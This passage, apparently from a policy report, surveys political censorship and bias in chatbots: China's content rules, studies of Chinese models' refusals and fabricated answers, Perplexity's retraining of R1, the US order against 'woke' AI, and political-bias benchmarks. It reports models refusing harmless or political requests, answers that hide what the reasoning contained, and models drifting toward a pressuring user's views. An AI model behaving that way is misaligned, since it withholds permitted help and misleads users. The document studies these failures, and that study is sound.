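The rules can affect a chatbot's answers at three stages. The first is the choice of training data. A web domain counts as one source, so if 6% of a news site's pages contain forbidden content, the company has to exclude the whole site. Companies that use foreign data, which includes data from Hong Kong and Taiwan, must combine it with domestic data in a "reasonable" proportion, which the standard does not define.

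For the second stage, post-training, the standard suggests training the model on safety examples and on the test questions, then testing it again. At least one reviewer has to approve each safety example, but reviewers need to check only a sample of ordinary examples.

The third stage is the hosted service, the app or API that runs on the company's computers. The company uses keyword lists and classifiers to check what users type, and must suspend service to people who repeatedly enter forbidden content.

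DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, let anyone download many of their models. Someone who runs a downloaded copy on their own computer avoids the company's filters but not the effects of its data selection and post-training. If the hosted service blocks a question that the same version answers locally under the same settings, the block came from the service. A refusal that also occurs in the local copy comes from the model's weights. *R1dacted* (2025) investigates censorship in local copies of DeepSeek's R1, with 30 questions on each sensitive topic.

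Researchers cannot tell from a local test which of the first two stages produced a restriction. They would need the base model, or would have to retrain the finished one and see what changed. Where a restriction is applied also matters outside China, because a foreign company that builds a product on a downloaded Qwen model avoids Alibaba's filters but inherits whatever Alibaba trained into the weights.

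### Refusals and errors

Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models (Baichuan, ChatGLM, Baidu's Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) with five American ones (three GPT and two Llama 2 models). They drew 145 questions about Chinese politics from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually, and events censored on social media. They asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations, in Chinese and, except for Ernie Bot, in English.

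In Chinese, Baichuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. Although Baichuan refused most often, its error rate of about 8% was within the American range.

Some of the inaccurate answers disputed the question's premise. One Chinese model replied that no official information identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Others left out the main fact. An answer about internet censorship, for example, described only lawful management of the internet. A few were invented, such as one model's claim that Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, was a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Such an answer may mislead a user more than a refusal, because nothing in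 it suggests that information is missing.

The gap could have causes other than regulation. Chinese companies might have less money or expertise, or their customers might want different things. General differences in technology or markets like these should also affect answers to less sensitive questions. Pan and Xu tested this with the 30 least sensitive of their questions and found that the two groups of models differed much less on them.

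Censored training text is harder to rule out as a cause, because the models refused most on the subjects on which China's censors have removed the most text from the web. If this were the main cause, however, the Chinese models should have refused much less in English. They refused somewhat less, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models.

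ChatGLM came out before the Measures took effect and refused least of the four, which fits the regulatory explanation. But it also came from a university environment, so this is weak evidence on its own. Pan and Xu say their study does not establish that the rules caused the refusals. They also used the API, while the consumer apps can delete whole conversations or suspend accounts.

### The same request about another country

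Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, better addressed the possibility that Chinese models are just more cautious. They gave ten models requests that differed only in their setting, which was China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place. The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the setting was China. A generally cautious model would have little reason to treat the settings differently.

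The researchers also varied whether a request only expressed an opinion or would help people act together. The chatbots refused the second kind more often, even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government. Earlier research on Chinese social media had likewise found that censors often left harsh criticism online but removed posts that could bring people onto the streets.

However, the models were less selective than the censors and also refused some criticism that did not involve organising. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because the state benefits from tolerating some public complaints, from which officials can learn about corruption and local grievances, while a company that lets its chatbot criticise the government gets no comparable benefit and risks a penalty.

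Liu and colleagues could not tell whether a given refusal came from the weights or from a filter, but the difference between settings also appeared among downloadable models. In Chinese, the models more often deflected a question than openly refused it. Counting only open refusals would therefore understate the restrictions on Chinese speakers.

### What DeepSeek's reasoning contained

DeepSeek's R1 shows users its chain of reasoning before its answer. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) looked for information that appeared in R1's reasoning but not in its answers. They asked R1, in Chinese and through DeepSeek's API, to comment on each of 646 topics from an archive of articles censored in China.

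The service blocked 12 topics (1.9%) completely, returning a blank response or the error message "Content Exists Risk". For another 72 (11.1%), the topic appeared in the reasoning but none of its keywords appeared in the answer. This happened most often with legal institutions, politics and history, and never with technology or the environment.

The researchers then gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and compared V3's answers with R1's. R1's answers more often omitted references to transparency, government accountability and civic mobilisation, and sometimes contained more state propaganda language.

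Counting keywords is a crude method, because an answer can discuss a protest without repeating the words of the question. The comparison group was also small. None of its 20 topics, all unrelated to Chinese politics, showed the problem, but if the problem were just as common among such topics, there would still be about a 9% chance of finding no cases in 20 (0.889²⁰ ≈ 0.09). V3 may also be an imperfect baseline, because DeepSeek trained it under the same rules and its answers could already omit things.

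Still, the 72 cases are good evidence that missing training data cannot explain everything, because R1 had enough information to discuss those topics in its reasoning. Either later training or a filter must have removed the material from its answers, and a study that uses the API cannot determine which.

### R1 1776

In February 2025, Perplexity, an American company that runs an AI search engine, released a retrained version of R1 called R1 1776, after the year of American independence. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* gives a commercial reason for the retraining. A model that avoids discussing Taiwan is of little use to an investor who asks how a Chinese invasion would affect Nvidia's share price.

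Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and collected about 40,000 user prompts in several languages, according to the entry for *R1 1776* in the directory There's AI For That. It then trained R1 on answers to those prompts that included the reasoning. Perplexity's model card, *R1 1776*, describes a test of more than 1,000 examples in which people and language models judged how likely the new version was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised answer. Perplexity reported that it had removed the censorship without harming the model's mathematics or reasoning.

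That is a small amount compared with R1's original training data. If it was enough to remove most of the refusals, the refusals probably came more from post-training than from gaps in the pre-training text, although Perplexity's examples may also have supplied some missing facts.

In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) found that the change was less complete than Perplexity's test suggested. They reported that a smaller version of R1 1776 resisted censorship at full precision but again refused in line with the Communist Party once compressed. Compression stores a model's internal numbers less exactly so that it runs on cheaper computers. The retraining seems to have hidden some refusals without removing them, so anyone who compresses such a model should test it again.

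Perplexity also calls R1 1776 "unbiased", but its test could not show this, because a model can answer every question about Taiwan or Tibet directly and still take the same side every time.

### Judgements of public figures

Models differ politically in how favourably they describe the same people, as well as in what they refuse to answer. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politicians, activists, writers and others in up to six languages. The first prompt was only "Tell me about" followed by the person's name. The same model then read the description in a new conversation and rated its author's likely opinion of the person on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive".

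Where Chinese models prompted in Chinese and American models prompted in English differed most, the American models were more favourable to opposition politicians from Hong Kong and to Chinese human rights activists. Most of the people the Chinese models rated more favourably were Chinese, Soviet, Russian or North Korean leaders.

Buyl and colleagues found that, averaged across all the models that worked in each language, answers in Chinese were more favourable to people who supported China, and answers in Russian to people who supported Russia or the Soviet Union. Answers varied in broadly similar ways with a model's country of origin, so a user who consults a Chinese model in Chinese gets both effects.

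Models from the same country also differed. Alibaba's Qwen rated people associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups relatively higher, while Baidu's model favoured central planning and was more supportive of China and Russia. The researchers suggest that Baidu develops its model for the domestic market and Alibaba for an international one. Both companies are subject to the same Measures, so the rules evidently allow some commercial choice. Among the American models, Gemini and Grok differed most, and Gemini was more progressive. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were closer to Grok than to Gemini.

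Each model rated its own descriptions, so some of the differences may come from how models read a text rather than how they write one. The study tested models from 2024 and did not try to identify causes. Co-author Tijl De Bie told PsyPost that the effects may be small in isolation but could matter given how widely people use these systems. He argues in Dolan (2026), *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, that governments should prevent AI monopolies instead of enforcing neutrality, much as democracies protect a free press without requiring newspapers to be neutral.

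### China's reasons, and restrictions elsewhere

The Chinese government says its rules are meant to promote the healthy development of generative AI, safeguard national security and the public interest, and protect people's lawful rights. Much of the standard fits these aims. Governments elsewhere also worry about privacy, discrimination and content that harms children, and false information from a chatbot can do real damage. The aims explain the political provisions less well, because the ban on harming the national image has no exception for accurate statements and so can cover a true report of official abuse.

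People often object that Western companies restrict political answers too, and refusal rates partly support them. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that in every language, Google's Gemini app often refused questions about political figures because of its safety filters. In the 2026 audit by Waight and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused slightly more prompts than DeepSeek V4 Pro. American filters can also restrict Chinese subjects. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked refusals from July to September 2025 and found that China's one-child policy was among the topics OpenAI's moderation tool flagged most. Rates differ greatly even between models from one company, with GPT-4.1 refusing 3.9% of requests and GPT-5 only 1.2%.

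A Chinese company that dropped its chatbot's political limits would break the law, and its registered competitors all have the same limits. Google, by contrast, could let Gemini discuss elections at any time, and users who dislike Gemini's refusals can switch to a competitor. The American government's rule on political bias in AI applies only to models the government buys.

Neither China nor Western companies do well on disclosure. China publishes its standard, and few Western companies give such exact figures for their own tests. Providers in China must also tell users about a service's limitations and summarise the models behind it. But the standard does not require them to publish their keywords or test questions, or to tell a user that a political rule caused a refusal. Most Western companies are just as secretive about their system prompts and filters.

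Chinese models and Gemini also refuse different subjects. Gemini refuses to discuss elections regardless of party, and voters can still look up the candidates elsewhere. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* found that Chinese models refused more questions about Chinese figures than about figures from other regions. These refusals protect the government that requires them, and people in China have fewer other places to look because that government also censors search engines and social media.

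## The United States rule against "woke" AI in government

The American government's rule on political bias in the AI it buys responds partly to the failure of a Google image generator. Google added the generator to its Gemini chatbot in early February 2024. Users soon found that it showed historical figures such as popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers as the wrong race or sex. Google paused the feature within weeks, after critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke", as Morris (2024) reports in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*.

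### How Gemini got history wrong

Gemini produced the pictures by sending a written description to a separate model, Imagen 2. By most accounts, it first rewrote the user's request to add diversity. A request for "a doctor" might become one for "an Indian woman doctor", and the user would see only the finished picture. This rewriting addresses a real fault in image models. Like the story-writing models described earlier, they tend to choose the majority repeatedly, so ten requests for a doctor may produce ten white men. But when someone asks for a medieval pope, the same rewriting produces a historically false picture.

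Google's senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world. He said the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and that Gemini had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan did not explain what the tuning consisted of, so it could have been retraining, a written instruction or both. It is still plausible that Google intended the diversity but not the errors, since a company trying to look inclusive would hardly have chosen to draw the Founding Fathers inaccurately.

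### Executive Order 14319

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). The order's first example of ideology distorting a model's output is the Gemini images, though it does not name Google. It also mentions a model that refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races, and one whose output stated that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

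Under the order, agencies may buy only language models developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires them to be nonpartisan and not to slant their answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily find out about them.

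A vendor can meet that transparency condition by disclosing the system prompt, the model's specifications or its test results. A chatbot with an openly stated slant, such as Gab's Arya, might therefore meet this part of the order, though it would hardly count as a nonpartisan tool.

The word "intentionally" also limits the rule. In the open models that researchers have examined, the left lean seems to come mostly from pre-training text that nobody selected for its politics. A developer who left that lean in place might not break the ban on encoding judgments, but an agency could still object that the model was not neutral. The order is therefore unclear on whether it allows the most common kind of political bias.

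### What vendors must disclose

The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how federal agencies spend money, had 120 days to turn the order into instructions. Its director, Russell Vought, issued them on 11 December 2025, three weeks late. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) repeats both of the order's principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI".

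Agencies must ask every vendor for four things:

- a policy on acceptable uses of the product
- a model, system or data card, which summarises matters such as training, known risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

Large developers already publish most of this. If an agency needs more, it can ask for system prompts, the types of output that filters block, and the results and methods of the vendor's bias tests. It can also ask whether any training took place abroad and whether the vendor changed the model to comply with another government's rules, which would include China's.

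The minimum disclosures might well not have revealed Gemini's fault, because they need not include the system prompt. The memo also sets weaker requirements for image generators than for language models. Agencies buying image generators must use it as a guide to which documents to request, but only "where practicable".

The memo covers any language model an agency buys, including one built into other software. New contracts must contain the requirements. Agencies should add them to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before using an option to extend one. National security systems are exempt, though Vought encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. Models under a free, open-source licence are also exempt from the contract requirements, but agencies should check them before use. The memo does not cover AI that a contractor uses for its own administration. It expires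 after two years unless the budget office extends it.

A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract. Under the order, the vendor must also pay to decommission the system after having a reasonable period to fix the problem.

Vought's memo does not say how neutral a model has to be. Unlike China's standard, it sets no required test or pass mark, and it mentions paired political prompts only as an example of what a vendor might use. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, calls the memo the federal government's most significant regulation of AI so far. The firm's reason is that the government buys so much that its terms can change how companies build products. But the firm considers the memo relatively limited, since it bans no particular model and mostly requires information.

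A piece on the legal website Lawfare criticized the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and giving existing contracts "a free pass". The first criticism is largely right, at least for the memo. The second is somewhat overstated, because agencies are supposed to change existing contracts before extending them, although the qualifier "to the extent practicable" lets them avoid doing so.

### How agencies applied it in 2026

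Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Energy Department issued its instructions on 8 May in a letter, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), which has the same main title as Vought's memo. The letter applies to purchases in which AI is a predominant part. It excludes management and operating contracts, under which contractors run most of the department's national laboratories, because the department was still working out how the policy should apply to research.

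The department's contract clause goes further than the order by requiring that a system "not systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default, whether or not anyone intended a slant. Contractors must test for ideological, demographic and viewpoint bias, using paired prompts where feasible, and check compliance again every year. They must correct, at their own expense, any systematic bias the government identifies. If they do not, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in the contractor's performance history or end the contract.

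Taken literally, the clause is demanding. A model that recommended Democrats as consistently as GPT-6.1 Sol did in Convovo's election test would seem to break it. A contractor could reply that a forced-choice test does not show a model's default behaviour, and the clause does not specify which kind of test counts.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that many other agencies use, took longer and made more changes. It published a draft clause in March, a second in June and the final version at the end of September. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the drafts, and *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the final text.

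| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to ensure that the model follows the two principles | Ensure that it does | "Reasonable efforts" to make it prioritise accuracy and objectivity |
| DEI named as a dogma | Yes | No | No |
| Government testing | Unannounced, with its own benchmarks | The same | For bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content" |
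| Vendor's decommissioning costs | No set limit | Limit set for each contract | At most 25% of the affected order |

The June draft was the strictest on neutrality. It listed the ways a slant could enter a model, including the choice of training data, fine-tuning, system prompts and the documents a model retrieves. A contractor could fail a test without having seen the benchmark. The government had to reveal the benchmark only if it used the result against the contractor. Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the draft, and the neutrality principles were one of the disputed points (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

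The final clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and no longer bans "partisan or ideological judgments". Contractors must still provide documents and test methods related to the principles if asked, and must report any change that materially increases bias within seven days. The government can suspend use of a model at any time. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. The law firm Wiley notes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) that formal rulemaking will follow, so the text could change again.

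Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the removal of the phrase with "Hallelujah". She told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that the changes reflect how unworkable the requirement is "both technically and contractually". GSA could not abandon it entirely, because the order still requires agencies to buy only models that follow the principles. A promise of reasonable efforts is hard to reconcile with that requirement, but a company can keep it, whereas no developer can guarantee how a language model will answer every political question.

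### Pressure outside government purchasing

Officials have also challenged chatbots that the government was not buying. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded records from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He treated the rankings as possible consumer deception. A chatbot can deceive people by inventing a quotation, but a ranking of presidents is largely an opinion, and in this case the user had asked for it.

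On the day Vought issued his memo, Trump signed another order, against state AI laws. It instructed the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs". The theory is that a company deceives its customers if it alters a true answer to satisfy a state. The order gave the example of a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which it said might force models to produce false results. xAI has since sued Colorado, arguing that the law violates its right to free speech.

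The Colorado law was mainly about decisions such as hiring and lending, not chatbots' political answers. A lender can often reduce unequal treatment without saying anything false, for example by removing an irrelevant question from its forms. The theory would fit better if a state made a chatbot deny accurate statistics. A policy statement from the commission would not bind the courts, so it could not settle whether federal law overrides Colorado's.

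Vice President JD Vance addressed the subject in a speech at Samford University in Alabama on 1 December 2026. Webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026) quotes him as saying that the creators of virtually every powerful "SI model", "with the possible exception of Elon Musk", are extremely secular and extremely progressive. He argued that they will embed their worldview in every answer unless they are accountable to the American people. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term Trump ordered federal agencies in September to use in place of AI (Molloy, 2026, *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well*). Federal documents since then may therefore use it for ordinary chatbots.

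Vance was right that most models lean left on many tests, but his explanation is weaker. A lean can arise in pre-training without developers inserting their own views, as seems to have happened with OLMo 3. In Talk Radio 1190's *Biased Bots* (2026), Larry Ward, a technology executive who agrees with Vance, blames "woke" programmers but also calls AI a reflection of what people put into it, and suggests using more varied sources. His second explanation fits the evidence better. Musk is also an odd exception, as Molloy objects, because xAI adjusted Grok's politics so often.

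Vance's main example was that Claude had rewritten a homeowner's security system so that it could not report an intruder's race or gender. If this happened as he described, it would match the part of the order's definition of DEI that covers suppressing facts about race or sex. But one security system is little evidence of how Claude discusses parties or policies. Vance also said that "the robot is trying to take away our right to free speech". The First Amendment protects speech only from the government, so a company's slanted chatbot would not violate it.

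### The case for the rule

The best argument for the order is that a buyer may choose what to buy. An agency that uses a chatbot to answer citizens' questions or summarise public comments has good reason to reject one that favours a party, just as it would expect a civil servant in the same job to be impartial. The order is mostly consistent with this argument. It limits its requirements to federal purchases and says the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market. The argument does not apply to Missouri's inquiry, because Bailey was not acting as a buyer.

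Supporters add that existing models lean left, so the government would otherwise be paying for biased tools. The evidence for a general left lean is good, but the order is poorly suited to correcting it. Its examples and its definition of DEI all concern race, sex and gender, whereas models have also tended to favour a larger welfare state and stronger environmental protection. A developer could remove every concept the order lists and still sell the government a model that leaned left on taxes. The Energy Department's clause, which covers any party or viewpoint, comes closer to what supporters say they want.

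### Whether the order takes a side

Critics object that the order defines some political views as bias. The text largely supports this objection. Its definition of DEI includes "critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism", and it names no right-wing dogma. Some of these concepts involve factual claims. Researchers can test whether employers reject applicants with typically Black names more often than equally qualified applicants with typically white ones. The truth-seeking principle would require a model to report the findings, but the neutrality principle could make a vendor nervous about including them. A user who asks directly about discrimination has prompted the answer, so the exception applies. It is less clear what a model should do when someone asks only why two neighbourhoods differ in wealth.

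The order also counts "manipulation of racial or sexual representation" as DEI. That describes the Gemini images well, where the manipulation made pictures less accurate. But it could equally describe an attempt to give Muslims their proportional share of a model's stories about Indian weddings, which would make the stories more representative. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) calls the order's implications for Black communities "deeply concerning".

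The later documents are more even-handed. Vought and GSA stopped naming DEI, and the Energy Department requires tests for demographic bias as well as ideological bias. But the order remains in force, and GSA's clause does not make clear what "unsolicited ideological content" means. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that the phrase could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks an official could still use the clause to "force the hand of a vendor", though he sees less room for political abuse than in the drafts.

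### The First Amendment

Critics object that the government could use contracts to control speech that the Constitution bars it from regulating directly. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government can decide what its money pays for, but cannot use funding to control what recipients say outside the programme it funds. Under that rule, a requirement about how a chatbot answers federal employees is probably allowed.

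Requirements about training are harder to classify. The order refers to how a model was "developed", and GSA's final clause requires reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" it. Companies usually train one model for all their customers, so a change made to win a federal contract could also alter what the public reads. A company could avoid this by giving the government a separate system prompt, and Vought's memo mentions customisable instructions as a feature agencies can ask about. But a prompt may not correct a political lean acquired in training, as xAI found with Grok.

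The duty to disclose is easier to defend than the duty to be neutral, because a vendor can reveal its instructions without changing any answer. The greater constitutional risk comes from vague terms applied by officials who can suspend a model at any time. A company that depends on federal contracts may avoid answers that annoy the administration, even if no official has asked it to. In its case against Colorado, xAI argues that a state violates free speech by influencing how a company trains its model. If that is right, the federal government needs a reason why it may do so, and its role as a buyer justifies control only over the version it buys.

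## Tests of political even-handedness

The US Energy Department does not specify how its contractors should test their models for ideological bias. The choice of test can determine the result, because different tests have ranked the same companies' models in very different orders. Google's Gemini, for example, came first in some comparisons and last in another.

### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

In October 2025, OpenAI described a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. The topics come from the platforms of the American parties and from cultural disputes, such as parenting and gender roles. Each topic has five questions: one neutral, one mildly liberal, one mildly conservative, and an emotionally charged version from each side. On immigration, for example, the neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, and the charged conservative question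 starts "Our country is being invaded".

GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, gave each answer a score between 0 (no bias) and 1 (very biased). It looked for five faults:

- dismissing the user's political viewpoint
- amplifying that viewpoint
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side where several legitimate views exist and the user has not asked for one
- refusing to answer without a valid reason

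The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored up to 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the answers OpenAI prepared as examples of objectivity did not score 0. The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions but worse on charged ones. Charged liberal questions biased their answers more than charged conservative ones did. The score does not measure which side the bias favours, so a model that flattered users on both sides could do as badly as one that always favoured the left.

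OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers show any sign of political bias. That figure counts all answers, most of which are not about politics, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. If one answer in 1,000 concerned politics, 0.01% of all answers would be 10% of the political ones. OpenAI does not say what share of answers concern politics. The test also leaves out web search, which ChatGPT often relies on for current politics.

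### Anthropic's paired requests

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of whether a model helps opposing sides equally well. The test uses 1,350 pairs of requests covering 150 topics and nine types of task, such as persuasive essays, stories, jokes and analysis. One request in a pair might be about the merits of the Democrats' health policy and the other about the merits of the Republicans'.

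Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the two answers together. A pair counted as even-handed if both answers were similarly detailed, helpful and well supported by evidence. Three careful paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score. The grader also recorded how often the answers acknowledged opposing views and how often the tested model refused.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest for even-handedness (97%), followed by Grok 4 (96%), Claude Opus 4.1 (95%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94%), GPT-5 (89%) and Meta's Llama 4 (66%). Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46% of its answers, compared with 34% for Grok 4. Llama 4 refused most often, 9% of the time, while Grok 4 hardly ever refused.

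The models ran under different conditions. Anthropic gave Claude, Grok and Llama their usual system prompts, and Claude's tells it to be even-handed. GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that a system prompt can noticeably change the result, so GPT-5 might have scored closer to Claude with similar instructions, although Gemini scored highest without a system prompt.

### Companies grading themselves and each other

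Both companies used their own models as judges, and GPT-5 thinking graded its own answers. A judge may have learned the same idea of neutral wording as other models from its company, and so miss a slant in their answers.

Anthropic checked its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, by having GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 grade a sample of the same answers. On even-handedness, GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 92% of the time and Opus 4.1 did so 94% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. Sonnet 4.5 also rated two competitors' models slightly above Claude, so its scores did not simply favour Anthropic's own models.

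High agreement among model graders shows that their grading is consistent, but they can all misjudge a slant in the same way because models from different companies learn from similar text. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) had models sort news articles by political leaning. The models often classed neutral articles as left-leaning, and they recognised 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content.

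GPT-5 and Claude disagreed most when grading Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one seemed helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Llama's low score therefore depends partly on whether an evasive answer counts as unequal treatment. It should count under Anthropic's definition, which requires the model to engage with both requests.

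Stray and colleagues criticise the companies' tests for being proprietary and opaque, for considering only the American division between liberals and conservatives, and for not testing how people rate the answers. The complaint about secrecy is unfair to Anthropic, which published its requests and grading instructions for anyone to reuse. But publication also lets developers train their models to pass the tests. OpenAI built its evaluation to train models as well as test them, so GPT-5's better score may partly reflect practice on similar questions.

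### Tests by outsiders

In its June 2026 test, the Washington Post sorted six chatbots' answers by whether they contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones or both. GPT-5.5 had the highest share of purely left-leaning answers, the 80% mentioned earlier. The Decoder reports shares of 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Arya, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest share, 7%, and all its other answers gave both sides. These percentages are all consistent with 30 answers per model, in which case Claude and Grok differed by one answer.

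Other researchers have measured slant by how ordinary Americans perceive it. Andrew Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 people judge the answers, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. On 18 of the 30 questions, people perceived nearly all the models as left-leaning. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that participants compared anonymous answers side by side. They saw Gemini as the most neutral and OpenAI's models as the most slanted.

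Democrats also saw a slant towards their own party, so these results are hard to explain as people mistaking accurate answers for biased ones because they dislike them. When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, people perceived less of a lean to the left, and the change was greatest among Republicans.

A 2026 benchmark from Vetto, a site that publishes tests of AI models, tests models in long conversations with an invented user who keeps pressuring them. It has 54 scenarios, six for each of nine political outlooks the user can hold. Each outlook combines progressive, centrist or traditional social views with left, centre or right economic views. A panel of four models judges the results. Models most often failed by drifting towards the user's view. Grok 4.3 came first and Gemini 3.1 Pro last.

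### Why the rankings disagree

The table compares three of the tests. A high figure is good in the first and third results columns and bad in the middle one.

| Company | Anthropic's score for even-handedness (2025) | Answers with only left-leaning arguments, Washington Post (2026) | Long conversations passed, Vetto (2026) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Google | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 30% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
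| xAI | 96% (Grok 4) | 40% (Grok 4.3) | 72% (Grok 4.3) |
| Anthropic | 95% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 43% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 57% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| OpenAI | 89% (GPT-5) | 80% (GPT-5.5) | 34% (GPT-5.5) |

Anthropic tested older models than the other two did, which may explain some of the differences. But the tests also reward different behaviour. A model that writes equally good essays for and against the death penalty when users request them would do well on Anthropic's test, even if each essay were entirely one-sided. If the same model gave only arguments against when asked whether the state should execute murderers, the Post's test would count it as left-leaning. This may be why Grok and Claude did so much better on Anthropic's test than on the Post's.

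Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on the Post's test, usually giving both sides in a single answer, but poorly on Vetto's, where it apparently often gave way when a user kept arguing. The balance the Post measured would help anyone who asks one quick question, while resistance to pressure matters more to someone who debates politics with a chatbot at length.

Vetto also gave each model three attempts at every scenario. GPT-5.5 passed 34% of single attempts. If every attempt had an independent 34% chance of passing, regardless of the scenario, GPT-5.5 would have passed at least one of its three attempts in about 71% of scenarios (1 − 0.66³). It did so in only 43%, so there must be scenarios that it failed almost every time.

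The models rank differently again in Stray and colleagues' approval ratings. The ordinary answers of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama got more approval from the liberal side on average, and only Grok's did not. This does not contradict Gemini's reputation for neutrality, because people may notice little slant in an answer and still like it less than their opponents do. The Gemini model that Stray and colleagues tested was also a smaller one, Gemini 3 Flash.

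### Forced choices

Questionnaires are even more sensitive to small decisions by the tester. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 12 studies that had given language models the Political Compass test. Ten used prompts meant to make the model choose one of the test's four options, none of which is neutral.

The researchers then presented the 62 statements to ten models without insisting on a choice. Five gave one valid answer or none, and the model that chose most often did so for only 76% of the statements. In a sample of 100 replies without a choice, 63 gave arguments for both sides. The researchers also tried increasingly forceful instructions, ending with a warning that the user would lose a job and a grandmother would die. GPT-4 still rarely chose an option, while GPT-3.5 did so at least 81% of the time.

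Slight changes in wording also moved the results. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 how it "perceives" each statement, it scored −1.5 on the economic scale and −1.9 on the social one. When they told it to "state" its opinion, it scored −3.2 and −4.4. Those two results are further apart than the positions the Political Compass website gave Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020.

When the models wrote short texts instead of picking an option, GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 statements, and Mistral 7B did so on 23. Neither switched the other way on any statement. The multiple-choice format therefore seems to have made these models more likely to agree. Most of the switches on economic questions moved them to the right. A questionnaire with many left-leaning statements could make a model that tends to agree look more left-wing than it is.

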